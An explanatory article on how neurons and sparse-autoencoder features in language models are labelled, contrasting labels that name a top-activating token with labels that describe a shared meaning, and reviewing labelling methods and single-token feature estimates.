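# Prime-token and semantic-pattern labels for neurons and features in language models

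## What is a feature label, and what are the two kinds?

A feature label is a written description, usually a few words long, of when one unit inside a language model activates. Researchers attach these labels by the thousand, and Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models, shows them on each unit's page. Two kinds are common. A prime-token label names the word or piece of a word on which the unit activates most strongly. A semantic-pattern label describes the meaning shared by the texts in which it activates. The two labels agree for some units but not for others. When they disagree, a reader who relies on the wrong one will expect the unit to activate where it doesn't, or will overlook many of the places where it does.

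### Tokens, neurons and activations

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a series of layers rewrites that list using the tokens that came before. By the middle layers, the numbers at the word "charge" reflect the sentence as well as the word. A unit in a later layer can therefore fire on "charge" in a court report and stay at zero on "charge" in a phone manual.

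The simplest such unit is the neuron. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define it as one of the intermediate dimensions of a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A neuron has one number at each token, called its activation, and counts as firing when that number is positive. One can guess what a neuron responds to by running a large body of text through the model and looking at where its activation is highest.

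The guess often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons.

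Bricken and colleagues also show that training can produce polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Suppose a toy model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and must handle four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model predicts that token correctly and splits its probability equally among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training lowers the loss, the neuron ends up with two meanings.

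### From neurons to features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to pull these mixtures apart. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe its input as the model's internal representation of a single token. Call that list of numbers x. The SAE rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

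The right-hand formula is the encoder. For each feature i, it measures how well x matches a learned pattern wᵢ, adds a learned offset cᵢ, and sets any negative result to zero. The results fᵢ(x) are the feature activations, and together they form the sparse code. The decoder, on the left, multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation, then adds the results and a constant b. Training penalises both the gap between x and the rebuilt version and the total amount of activation, which pushes most features to zero on most tokens. Some designs instead set a hard limit on the number of active features. The SAE in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has 6,144 hidden units, of which only eight can be active at once.

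A feature, which some papers call a "latent", is a direction in the model's internal activations. It has an activation at every token, so it can be interpreted in the same way as a neuron. Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mix of non-English languages.

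The separation is incomplete. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) points out that many descriptions of SAE features still cover more than one concept. Researchers also still work with neurons, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) labels them directly. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but the problem of labelling is much the same either way.

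Labels exist because there are too many features to study one at a time. The GPT-2 dictionaries on Neuronpedia have 24,576 features for a single layer of a small model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, but that still leaves about 12 million. Studying each of those for one minute would take a person 22 years without a break. In practice, another language model, called the explainer, writes each feature's label from a handful of examples.

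### Two labels for one feature

Consider an invented feature that fires on "charge" in legal texts, and also on "indict" and "accuse". Four short texts show its behaviour:

| Text | What the feature does |
|---|---|
| The prosecutor read the **charge** aloud to the jury. | Fires at "charge", more strongly than anywhere else |
| The phone holds its **charge** for two days. | Does not fire |
| The grand jury voted to **indict** the mayor. | Fires at "indict", less strongly |
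| She watered the tomatoes before breakfast. | Does not fire |

This feature's prime-token label is "charge", and its semantic-pattern label is "accusing someone of a crime". The prime-token label correctly identifies the strongest token, but using it to predict when the feature fires gives the wrong answer for both the phone and mayor examples.

A single feature can have labels of both kinds. One feature in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has two labels on Neuronpedia, "the word 'prime' in various contexts" and "references to the concept of 'prime' in various contexts", which differ only in emphasis. (It is a coincidence that the word is "prime".) The two labels for a feature in an early layer of the same model differ more. One describes words related to prioritization or importance, and the other describes the word "prime" and its variations in the context of time or quality. In each pair,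 GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one label and GPT-4o mini wrote the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the more word-bound label for the late feature but the more semantic one for the early feature, so the choice of explainer did not determine the kind of label.

A person can also derive a semantic label by generalising from a list of tokens. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) does this for two features. The strongest tokens for the first include "matrix", "rows" and "theta", and the paper calls it a structured-mathematics feature. The list for the second contains "think", "values", "formula", "remember" and "must", along with some common function words. The paper interprets this feature as procedural and evaluative language, but describes that reading as suggestive only.

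In the strict sense, a feature's prime token is the token where the feature activates most strongly, across whatever text researchers have searched. The term is not standard, and no published paper appears to use it in this sense. The usual wording is "top-activating" or "max-activating" token. Neuronpedia, for instance, gives an explainer a list headed "max activating tokens", separate from the list of top texts.

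Papers that use other names for the prime token often calculate something slightly different. The "pivot token" in *Neuron to Graph* (2023) is the token with the strongest activation within one example, so a neuron can have a different one in each text. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) uses "core-tokens", the 100 tokens with the highest average activation, and *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) uses "highest activating tokens", the five that account for most of the variance. A token that activates a neuron very strongly once and hardly ever again could be the prime token under the strict definition but rank too low on average activation to be included in a list like the core-tokens.

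Whether a prime token is found also depends on the search. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a feature whose stored examples on Neuronpedia do not contain the token "endforeach". When the paper's automated agent tried tokens one by one in six short templates, "endforeach" activated the feature most strongly overall. Some features have no prime token. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), each feature has one activation for a whole stretch of 128 tokens, and the explainer is instructed not to look for a trigger token, so only a semantic-pattern label makes sense.

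### What may be true behind a label

Suppose that someone has seen only the strongest examples of the "charge" feature, and that all of them are court reports with the word "charge" in them. At least four different features could have produced those examples:

1. The feature follows the token "charge" anywhere. It would fire on the phone and not on "indict".
2. It follows the token "charge" in legal texts only. Neither the phone nor "indict" would set it off.
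3. It follows the meaning, whatever the token. It would fire on "indict" and "accuse", and perhaps on their French equivalents, but not on the phone.
4. It follows several unrelated things, of which criminal charges happen to be the strongest. It might even fire on the tomatoes.

The invented feature is of the third sort by construction. With a real one nobody knows in advance, and researchers have found all four.

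Many units respond to a single token wherever it appears. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that the most common type of neuron to recur across separately trained models was the "unigram" neuron, which is active almost exactly when the current token is one particular word or part of a word. A label in *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B as responding to the token "Rolla" anywhere in a text. Dictionaries can also contain features like this. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) reports that many features in the GPT-2 family of dictionaries that includes the two "prime" features mostly follow simple statistics of the input.

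Bricken and colleagues call the second kind token-in-context features, and were surprised by how many they found. One of their dictionaries held over a hundred features that responded primarily to "the", each in a different context. *From Input to Output* describes a feature that depends heavily on context. It stayed at zero when the agent placed each of 255,994 candidate tokens alone at the start of a text, but it fired for 39 of them when the word "Despite" came first.

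The best-known example of a feature that responds to meaning regardless of the token is the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Templeton and colleagues. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, and it also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Many other features in the same dictionaries respond to one concept across several languages. The shared pattern does not have to be a topic. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies a neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, a property of the surrounding text that could show up at almost any word. The neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean belongs to the fourth sort, and no single phrase of either kind adequately describes it.

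These cases are not sharply separated. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) says features often match grammatical structures as well as specific tokens and semantic patterns, and a feature for direct objects, for example, fits none of the four cases comfortably. "Semantic" is also ambiguous. *TopK Language Models* (2025) uses a neuron's average activation on each token to measure how far its high activations concentrate on tokens with related meanings. Such a measure can group "charge" with "indict" and "accuse", but it cannot distinguish charging a suspect from charging a phone, because it averages the neuron's activations over both uses of the word.

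All four possibilities concern the input, the text that makes a feature fire. An active feature also affects the output by making some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguish two things a neuron's label might mean: that the neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to the concept, or that it plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. Templeton and colleagues likewise check separately whether a feature is specific to its concept and whether changing its activation changes the model's behaviour.

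The labels "charge" and "accusing someone of a crime" both leave out the invented feature's effect on the next token. The feature might raise the probability of "against" or of the names of crimes, or it might have little effect. The effect is easier to see for a feature in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, which fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words such as "denominator". It also fires on "special" and "this", which is reasonable for a feature that predicts a mathematical noun phrase but makes little sense for one about the word "the".

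## How are labels written, and why do they often settle on one token?

The explainer is given only a few snippets of text with some record of where the feature fired. The label therefore depends on which snippets are included, how they are formatted, and how long an answer the prompt allows.

### OpenAI's original procedure

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Most current methods build on theirs. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps:

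1. Run 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's training data, each 64 tokens long, through the model.
2. Record every neuron's activation at every token.
3. For each neuron, keep the five excerpts that contain its highest activations.
4. Give GPT-4 those excerpts along with the activations, and have it write a short description.

Five excerpts out of 60,000 is one in 12,000, so each label rests on a tiny and extreme part of what the neuron does.

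*Semantic Regexes* (2025) reprints Neuronpedia's version of the prompt. Each line gives one token and its activation, from 0 to 10. The explainer must summarise in one sentence what the neuron responds to, without listing example words. The worked examples then repeat the excerpts, showing only the tokens with nonzero activations and their values, without the surrounding text. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence, "the main thing this neuron does is find", which the explainer completes. That wording makes it hard to describe a neuron that does two unrelated things.

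The worked examples also show the explainer what a good answer looks like, and two of the three sample answers describe a meaning rather than a specific token. In one example, the only active token is "arrest", from "massive cardiac arrest", and the sample answer is "words related to physical medical conditions". In another, the strongest token is "this", from "we all in this together", and the sample answer is "phrases related to community". An explainer that imitates these examples will generalise from a single word, even if the neuron responds only to that word.

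According to the paper's contribution notes, Leo Gao was the first on the team to notice that the explanations were overly broad. A label that names a single token can also be too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that later built its own labelling tools, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad for that feature because it covers every other use of the word. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of its labels scored at least 0.8, meaning that they accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour on its top examples, but the vast majority scored poorly.

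### From columns of numbers to marked text

Lee and colleagues suspected that the columns of numbers were hard to read, and noted that this format took four times as many tokens as the text alone. They tried several simpler formats, including the text with brackets around the highly active tokens, and the text followed by a list of those tokens.

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, showing the text followed by a list of top tokens worked best. The resulting labels scored 0.21 on average, against 0.17 for the original format, where the score is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those another model predicts from the label. Labels score higher when they pick out the right tokens, so this measure may favour labels that name them. But five of the authors, who rated labels without knowing which format had produced them, also preferred the format with the list, by 4.3 out of 5 to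 3.5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the formats did about equally well, so the list seems to help mainly when the explainer is weak.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) run ten million tokens of text through the model and collect 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each snippet gives their activations. The researchers prompt the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe what the snippets have in common, and discourage it from giving examples of important tokens. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

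The choice of text limits the examples available to the explainer. One team tested a dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B by feeding the model the ten million tokens in stretches of 256. About 15% of the features never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, only 5% never fired, which suggests that some features need a long run of text before they fire.

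The marks can hide weaker activations. Neuronpedia runs a version of this format with the top 20 snippets, and marks only tokens above 60% of the feature's maximum. Suppose the invented "charge" feature peaks at 10 on "charge" and reaches 5 on "indict". In a snippet with both words, only "charge" would be marked, and the explainer couldn't tell that the feature also fired on "indict". *Semantic Regexes* uses a 30% cut-off instead, and reports that the marks became more consistent.

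In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) add a selection step. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, they generate 25 candidate labels and keep the one that best helps a second model predict the neuron's activations. They show five candidates for a neuron in the last layer, written from snippets in English, Russian and Italian. A semantic candidate, which began "mentions of stability, reliability", scored 0.08, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

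Choosing among the candidate labels also introduces a bias. Choi and colleagues test the candidates on 20 top-activating excerpts from fresh text and five random ones, so a label that describes only the neuron's strongest activations is barely penalized.

### Neuronpedia's short labels

Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a format that produces much shorter labels. Its settings page, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, describes it as an attempt to replicate the method that Anthropic used for its attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features contribute to a model's next token. The explainer receives four things:

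- the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly
- the token that comes immediately after each of them
- the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most, a logit being the score that the model gives to a possible next token
- the top texts, cut to 24 tokens around the peak

EleutherAI calculates a list of raised tokens by multiplying the feature's direction dᵢ by the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into logits. The list therefore does not depend on any example text.

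For the sentence about the prosecutor, the three formats would look roughly like this:

| Format | What the explainer would see |
|---|---|
| Numbers (Bills and colleagues) | `The 0`, `prosecutor 0`, `read 0`, `the 0`, `charge 10`, `aloud 0`, each on its own line |
| Marked text (Paulo and colleagues) | `The prosecutor read the <<charge>> aloud`, followed by the activation of "charge" |
| Separate lists (Lin) | Strongest token: "charge". Next token: "aloud". Then the ten raised tokens and the sentence itself |

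The explainer looks for a pattern in the lists and must answer briefly. The prompt includes examples of concise answers and of padding to avoid. A program then tidies the answer. If the tokens after the peak share a pattern, the label is "say" followed by that pattern.

Lin argues that the method has three advantages. First, the raised tokens often show what a feature is about when its top texts seem unrelated, as with one feature that the new method labels "cities". Second, the list of following tokens reveals features that predict a particular next token, such as "say 8", which methods that focus on the peak usually miss. Third, short labels are quicker to read and fit into a crowded diagram. When every top token is "story", older methods tend to produce "tokens related to the word 'story'". For another feature, the new method replaced a 23-word description with "sounds".

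EleutherAI had already tried giving its explainer extra information, including the raised tokens, and found no significant improvement in scores. Those scores measure only whether a label predicts where a feature fires, so they could not show whether the new labels described the feature's effect on the output any better.

Lin also warns that the new method may do worse at finding subtle patterns across longer texts, because it strongly favors short labels and often works from lists of tokens without their full context, though he has not yet found a clear case of this. That is weak evidence that the method avoids the problem, since a missed pattern would show up only if someone checked the label against longer texts, and the post gives examples but no scores. Neuronpedia ran the method on ten layers of its Gemma 2 2B dictionaries and shows the resulting labels by default when a user hovers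 over a feature in an attribution graph.

A later format, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, has the same settings but gives fewer instructions, for use with stronger explainers. One of its published labels contains the explainer's working notes instead of an answer, and the notes repeat the rules. According to these notes, the answer should be 3 to 20 words long, but it may also be a single word. It should describe a pattern without listing tokens, and it must not include phrases such as "words related to".

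The ban on "words related to" can make labels ambiguous. The phrase is unnecessary for a feature that fires only on "story". For the "charge" feature, however, "charge" and "words related to charges" mean different things, and without the phrase a reader can't tell which is meant. The label "sounds" probably names a category, because the text beside it on Neuronpedia mentions a music sting and a "metallic-twang". The label "gather" appears beside "Students gather for lunch" and could refer to the word or the idea.

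Longer labels are not always better. *Semantic Regexes* found that, on the same sets of features, the median label length was 55 characters for the original number format and 139 for marked text. In a study with 24 AI experts, some of the extra wording was misleading. One feature fired on forms of "expected to", and its label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation about future events. A participant took this addition as a requirement and wrote a sentence containing "expected to" as an example that should not activate the feature, but it activated the feature strongly. But another feature fired on days of the week in full sentences, and its label said only "days of the week". Many participants therefore wrote single words like "Monday", which barely activated it.

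### Why the strongest token wins

Labels often settle on one token mainly because the explainer is given only the top examples. Suppose the "charge" feature fires 1,000 times on "charge", with activations between 8 and 10, and 5,000 times on "indict" and "accuse", with activations between 4 and 6. Only one firing in six is on "charge", but those firings fill all of the top 20 places, and would fill all of the top 1,000. Rewording the prompt would not put "indict" into the label, except by a lucky guess. Choi and colleagues chose top examples because earlier work had found them useful, but they acknowledge that some neurons mattered to the model's behaviour at lower activations, which their labels might not describe.

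Repetition narrows the sample further. In the working notes that repeat the rules, the list of ten top tokens contains "locked" four times and "time" twice, so only six tokens are different. In its notes, the explainer traces "locked" to several occurrences of one phrase, "Unlocked must remember context". A phrase that recurs in the source text can fill much of the list without adding information about the feature. Here the explainer never reached an answer, so the repetition didn't lead to a one-word label.

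Separate lists also make the context harder to use. Another set of notes on Neuronpedia gives the strongest tokens as "itt", "of", "to", "Q", "Sho" and "Pak", and the following tokens as "in", "EGF", "study", ":", "oting" and "Tong". Pairing the lists in order gives "ittin", "of EGF", "to study", "Q:", "Shooting" and "Pak Tong". The explainer instead paired "to" with ":" and "oting". Its guesses for the source of "itt" were a word like "credit" or "benefit", and then "Acinetobacter", although the first text contained the word "melittin". Difficulty matching tokens to their sentences could easily lead an explainer to rely on the tokens alone.

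The evidence about short windows is weaker. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token snippets to work badly for features that depend on longer stretches of text, and leave those features for later work. But scores hardly changed when they varied the snippet length. Short windows may therefore do little harm to most labels but still produce bad ones for the few features that depend on text several sentences back. The 24 tokens in Neuronpedia's format will often be too few to show whether "charge" comes from a court report or a novel about a trial.

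The resulting labels often repeat a word from the text. Neuronpedia also has a simpler format, *np_max-act*, which leaves out the raised tokens and, according to its description, "forces concise explanations". Of the 20 recent labels on its page, 13 repeat a word, part of a word or a digit from the snippet beside them, including "many", "office", "or" and three instances of "cute". On the page for *np_max-act-logits*, 7 of 20 do. The two pages cover different features and explainers, so the difference may be unrelated to the raised tokens.

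Two explainer models can label the same feature differently even when they use the same method. On the np_max-act-logits page, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled one feature in Gemma 2 2B "con", and GPT-4.1 nano labelled it "science/tech". The snippet beside the labels is about a study population "non-consecutively included". Labels in the older *oai_token-act-pair* format can also disagree. On Neuronpedia's page for that format, GPT-4o mini gave one feature a label about economic agreements or negotiations, and GPT-4o gave it a label about names of places.

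A label that settles on one token may also be correct. Neuronpedia has working notes for a feature whose top tokens are all "fact" in various capitalisations. The explainer alternated between two labels, the concept of factual information and "fact" followed by common word parts. The top texts included "factories" and "factoextra", the name of a software package. The word "factories" is unrelated to factual information, so the token label fits this feature better than the concept label.

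### What changes when the sample is wider

If top examples cause the trouble, including weaker ones should help. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 features, giving the explainer top examples, random examples from everywhere the feature fired, or a fixed number from each level of activation. Another model then used each label to distinguish 100 texts where the feature fired from 100 where it did not. The texts where it fired were spread evenly from weak to strong activations. The model judged whole texts in one test, called detection, and whether the right tokens were marked in the other, called fuzzing. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test.

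Labels from top examples scored lower on average in both tests. They were better at excluding texts where the feature didn't fire, but they missed more of the texts where it did, especially at weak activations. EleutherAI had found the same with GPT-2 features in 2024. Paulo and colleagues point out that the difference would not appear if the test included only the strongest examples. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues write in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations typically have this flaw.

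One feature in Paulo and colleagues' paper fires on "buffer". When the explainer was given the top examples, it described a buffer as something that separates or protects, whether in physical barriers, chemistry or data processing. When it was given a random sample, it described words about separation, such as "buffers", "zones" and "cushions", and also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". This second, broader label scored 0.93 on detection and 0.95 on fuzzing, while the first scored 0.74 and 0.80.

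The narrow label was semantic in form, not a prime-token label. It described a concept, and the explainer had no reason to doubt from the top examples that the feature followed that concept. The wider sample contained words that share letters with "buffer" but have little to do with its meaning. Top examples can therefore make a feature look more semantic than it is, since a single word used in its ordinary sense has the same meaning in each example.

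A second feature in the same paper shows the opposite result. Given the feature's top examples, the explainer wrote a label about food and food-related events, mentioning leftovers and eating, serving or storing food. This label scored 0.89 on both tests. Given random examples, it wrote that the tokens often appear next to prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, little better than guessing.

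So top examples don't always lead to a label about one token, and in this case they showed a meaning that the wider sample obscured. This is probably because, as EleutherAI observed, weak activations tend to have less to do with what a feature represents. Prepositions and articles occur in almost any English text, and the random snippets seem to have contained little else that the explainer could base a label on.

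## How many features respond to little more than a single token?

Some features respond to little more than one token, and a prime-token label describes them correctly. Estimates of how common they are range from about 0.1% to 45% of features in one family of GPT-2 Small dictionaries, because researchers have used different tests and looked at different layers.

### Running tokens one at a time

Dooms and Wilhelm give the high estimate, that 35% to 45% of features mainly reconstruct a common single token. They also estimate that almost 70% reconstruct a common pair of tokens. Some features must do both, since the shares add up to more than 100%.

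The paper does not explain how it arrived at those two figures, but it describes a closely related test on layer 8, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Dooms and Wilhelm ran single tokens through the model, each preceded only by the marker that opens every text, and recorded which features fired. They found that 76% of the layer's features fired on at least one of these tokens. For 39% of those features, the results correctly predicted the feature's top token, and for 66% they predicted at least one of its tokens. Those are about 30% and 50% of all the features in the layer.

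The other 24% of features need more text before they fire. A minority of the layer's features did not respond to any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens. The paper reports that these features showed more interesting semantic behaviour.

Dooms and Wilhelm also sorted the layer's first 21 features by hand. Nine respond to a single token, such as "told", "example" or "recipe" (with its plural). Four respond to a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", and three respond to pairs, such as any token that comes after "sorry". The other five depend on wider context or have no clear pattern. Nine out of 21 is 43%, in line with the estimate, but 21 features are far too few to confirm it.

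### Gap and purity

The low estimate comes from a stricter test. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the ICLR conference, examined 3.5 million features in five models and found that single-token features are concentrated in layer 0. What appears to be the full version, by Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, covers 3.9 million features in six models and gives the formulas. For each feature, it takes the 20 strongest firings listed on Neuronpedia and calculates two numbers:

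gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

purity = (firings on the most frequent token) / 20

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations, and purity ignores capital letters and leading spaces. If a feature's two strongest firings are 10 and 6.5, and 14 of its top 20 are on "told", its gap is 0.35 and its purity is 0.7. Cho and colleagues count a feature as single-token if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and the token begins a word. In GPT-2 Small, the count depends heavily on these choices:

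| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Token must begin a word | Features found | Share of features in all 12 layers | Labels that contain the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 2.4% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 1.4% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 0.12% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.05% | 81% |

The paper reports a main result of 1.48%, but this is the 364 features found across all 12 layers divided by the number of features in one layer. Of the 364, 91% are in layer 0, where the model has not yet passed information between tokens, so a feature has little besides the token to respond to. The other eleven layers have only about 33 such features combined, whereas Dooms and Wilhelm found nine among just 21 features in layer 8.

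The definition of the gap probably explains much of this difference. It compares the two strongest firings even when both are on the same token. A feature that fired at 10 on one "told" and at 9.8 on the next would have a gap of only 0.02 and would fail the test, although it follows a single token very closely. The whole-word rule then removes 3,863 of the 4,227 remaining features, and a prime-token label could suit many of those too.

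Purity has the opposite weakness. The invented "charge" feature has a purity of 1 because its thousands of weaker firings on "indict" and "accuse" never reach the top 20.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether each feature's label on Neuronpedia contains its top token. With their main settings, 64% of the labels for single-token features did, compared with 8% for other features. The other 36% of labels for single-token features omitted the token, even though those features had passed a strict test for following it.

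The rate falls with model size, from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B, all calculated in the same way, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The rate rises with dictionary size. Cho and colleagues found more single-token features in wider SAEs, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that features in larger GPT-2 dictionaries each respond to fewer tokens.

The type of dictionary also matters, but the test itself affects this comparison. The workshop paper reports about 46 times as many single-token features in dictionaries for Gemma 2 as in dictionaries for a Llama model of similar size, as do Cho and colleagues. According to Cho and colleagues, their test finds almost none in the Llama dictionaries because a conversion step after training changed how the activations are distributed. They then searched the same dictionaries for features whose direction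 closely matches one token's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model first represents that token. They found 2,872, or 0.27% of the features. This percentage isn't a reliable base rate either, because the method accepts only features from the top 1% of each layer.

A feature that reconstructs a token can also carry context. If "charge" alone makes a feature fire, the token is sufficient in that setting, but the feature might still fire more strongly in court reports, or not fire after certain words. The context-specific features for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found could all have a purity of 1. Dooms and Wilhelm have a more informative test. They take the text on which a feature fires most strongly and keep only the last token, then the last two, and so on, until the activation reaches 90% of its original value. The number of tokens needed shows how much context the feature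 uses. They use the test to compare types of dictionary and do not give an overall rate.

### Why ordinary training favours these features

An ordinary SAE learns to rebuild the model's activations at each token separately. If xₜ is the list of activations at token t and x̂ₜ is the rebuilt version, the main part of the loss is

average over all tokens of ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²

Nothing in this formula connects a token with the one before it. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that the SAE treats tokens as independent, although the meaning of a passage usually changes slowly from one word to the next.

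A feature that reduces the error by an amount D at a fraction p of tokens lowers the average loss by p × D, so training favours features for which both numbers are large. Dooms and Wilhelm give two reasons why p × D is high for features that respond to common tokens and short phrases.

The first concerns D. The last few tokens largely determine the model's activations, so a feature that captures them removes much of the error. At every layer of GPT-2 Small, activations calculated from the last three tokens alone generally approximated those calculated from the full text well. Dooms and Wilhelm also compared the activations at the end of each prompt with those of every token run on its own. In more than 20% of prompts, the closest match was the prompt's own final token. This held at every layer they tested, even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

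The second reason concerns p. Some short sequences occur over a million times more often than a typical one in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. If some of an SAE's features are specific to the most frequent tokens, the SAE should reconstruct those tokens more accurately. Dooms and Wilhelm found this at layers 5, 8 and 11. The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation. Cho and colleagues found that two-thirds of single-token features respond to words ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th by frequency, about 2.5 times the baseline rate. Only 4.6% respond to function words such as "the" and "of", while 52% respond to ordinary nouns. They also tested whether the features were distributed in proportion to token frequency and clearly rejected that hypothesis.

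Alternatively, the language model itself may represent little beyond shallow patterns, in which case no change to the SAE would help. Researchers can test this by changing how they train the SAE while leaving the language model unchanged.

### A lookup table for tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm's solution, the Tokenized SAE, supplies the token's contribution directly, so that features don't have to. It adds one term to the ordinary decoder:

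x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + W(t)

W(t) is a vector looked up in a table by the current token t. The encoder stays the same, so the table affects what the features need to reconstruct but not how the SAE calculates their activations. Each vector starts as half of the model's activations for that token on its own, and training then adjusts it. Because each entry is used only when its token appears, the table needs a much higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE.

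On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Tokenized SAEs rebuilt the activations as well as ordinary SAEs while using about 25% fewer active features. In a version of the lone-token test that counted only strong activations, fewer than 5% of the Tokenized SAEs' features fired on any single token. Tokenized SAEs also reached the ordinary SAE's final accuracy six to ten times faster during training.

Dooms and Wilhelm then rated 20 features from each dictionary without knowing which dictionary they came from. On a complexity scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep semantics, features from an ordinary SAE averaged 1.7, and those from its tokenized counterpart averaged 3.0. The tokenized features were also more consistent, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.4. Dooms and Wilhelm warn that these samples are small. The publicly available GPT-2 dictionary scored 2.5 for complexity, so the size of the improvement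 depends on which ordinary SAE is used for comparison.

The method moves information about single tokens into the table and leaves longer phrases to the features. Among the first 25 features of one Tokenized SAE, several still respond to short combinations such as "shown that" and "found that", or a number followed by "feet" or "meters". The table can't store these because it has only one entry per token. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending it to longer sequences, which would require an efficient way to store them.

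The table also helped in preliminary tests on Pythia 1.4B, a larger model. Replacing the model's activations at layer 12 with an SAE's reconstruction worsened its predictions, increasing the loss by 7.6% with an ordinary SAE and by 4.5% with a tokenized one. At layer 20 the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%, so the table removed a smaller share of the increase there.

### Rewarding features that stay active

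Bhalla and colleagues first presented temporal SAEs in November 2025 to address the missing connection between neighbouring tokens. They designate 20% of the features as high-level and the other 80% as low-level. The loss has two reconstruction terms, one that uses only the high-level features and one that uses all of them, so the low-level features only have to supply what the high-level ones miss.

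A third term applies only to the high-level features and encourages them to remain similar from one token to the next. Training takes a batch of N pairs of neighbouring tokens from different texts. Let zᵢ be the high-level activations at the second token of pair i, yᵢ those at the first, and s their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The term is

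−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(zᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, yⱼ) ]

plus a matching term with the two tokens' roles reversed. The loss is low when a token resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles tokens from other texts.

A simple penalty on change would be lowest if the features never changed. The comparison with other texts prevents this by making the term higher for constant features than for features that distinguish the texts. Suppose the batch contains two pairs. If each token has a similarity of 0.9 with its own neighbour and 0.1 with the other text's token, the term is about 0.37. If the features are constant, every similarity is 1 and the term rises to ln 2, or about 0.69.

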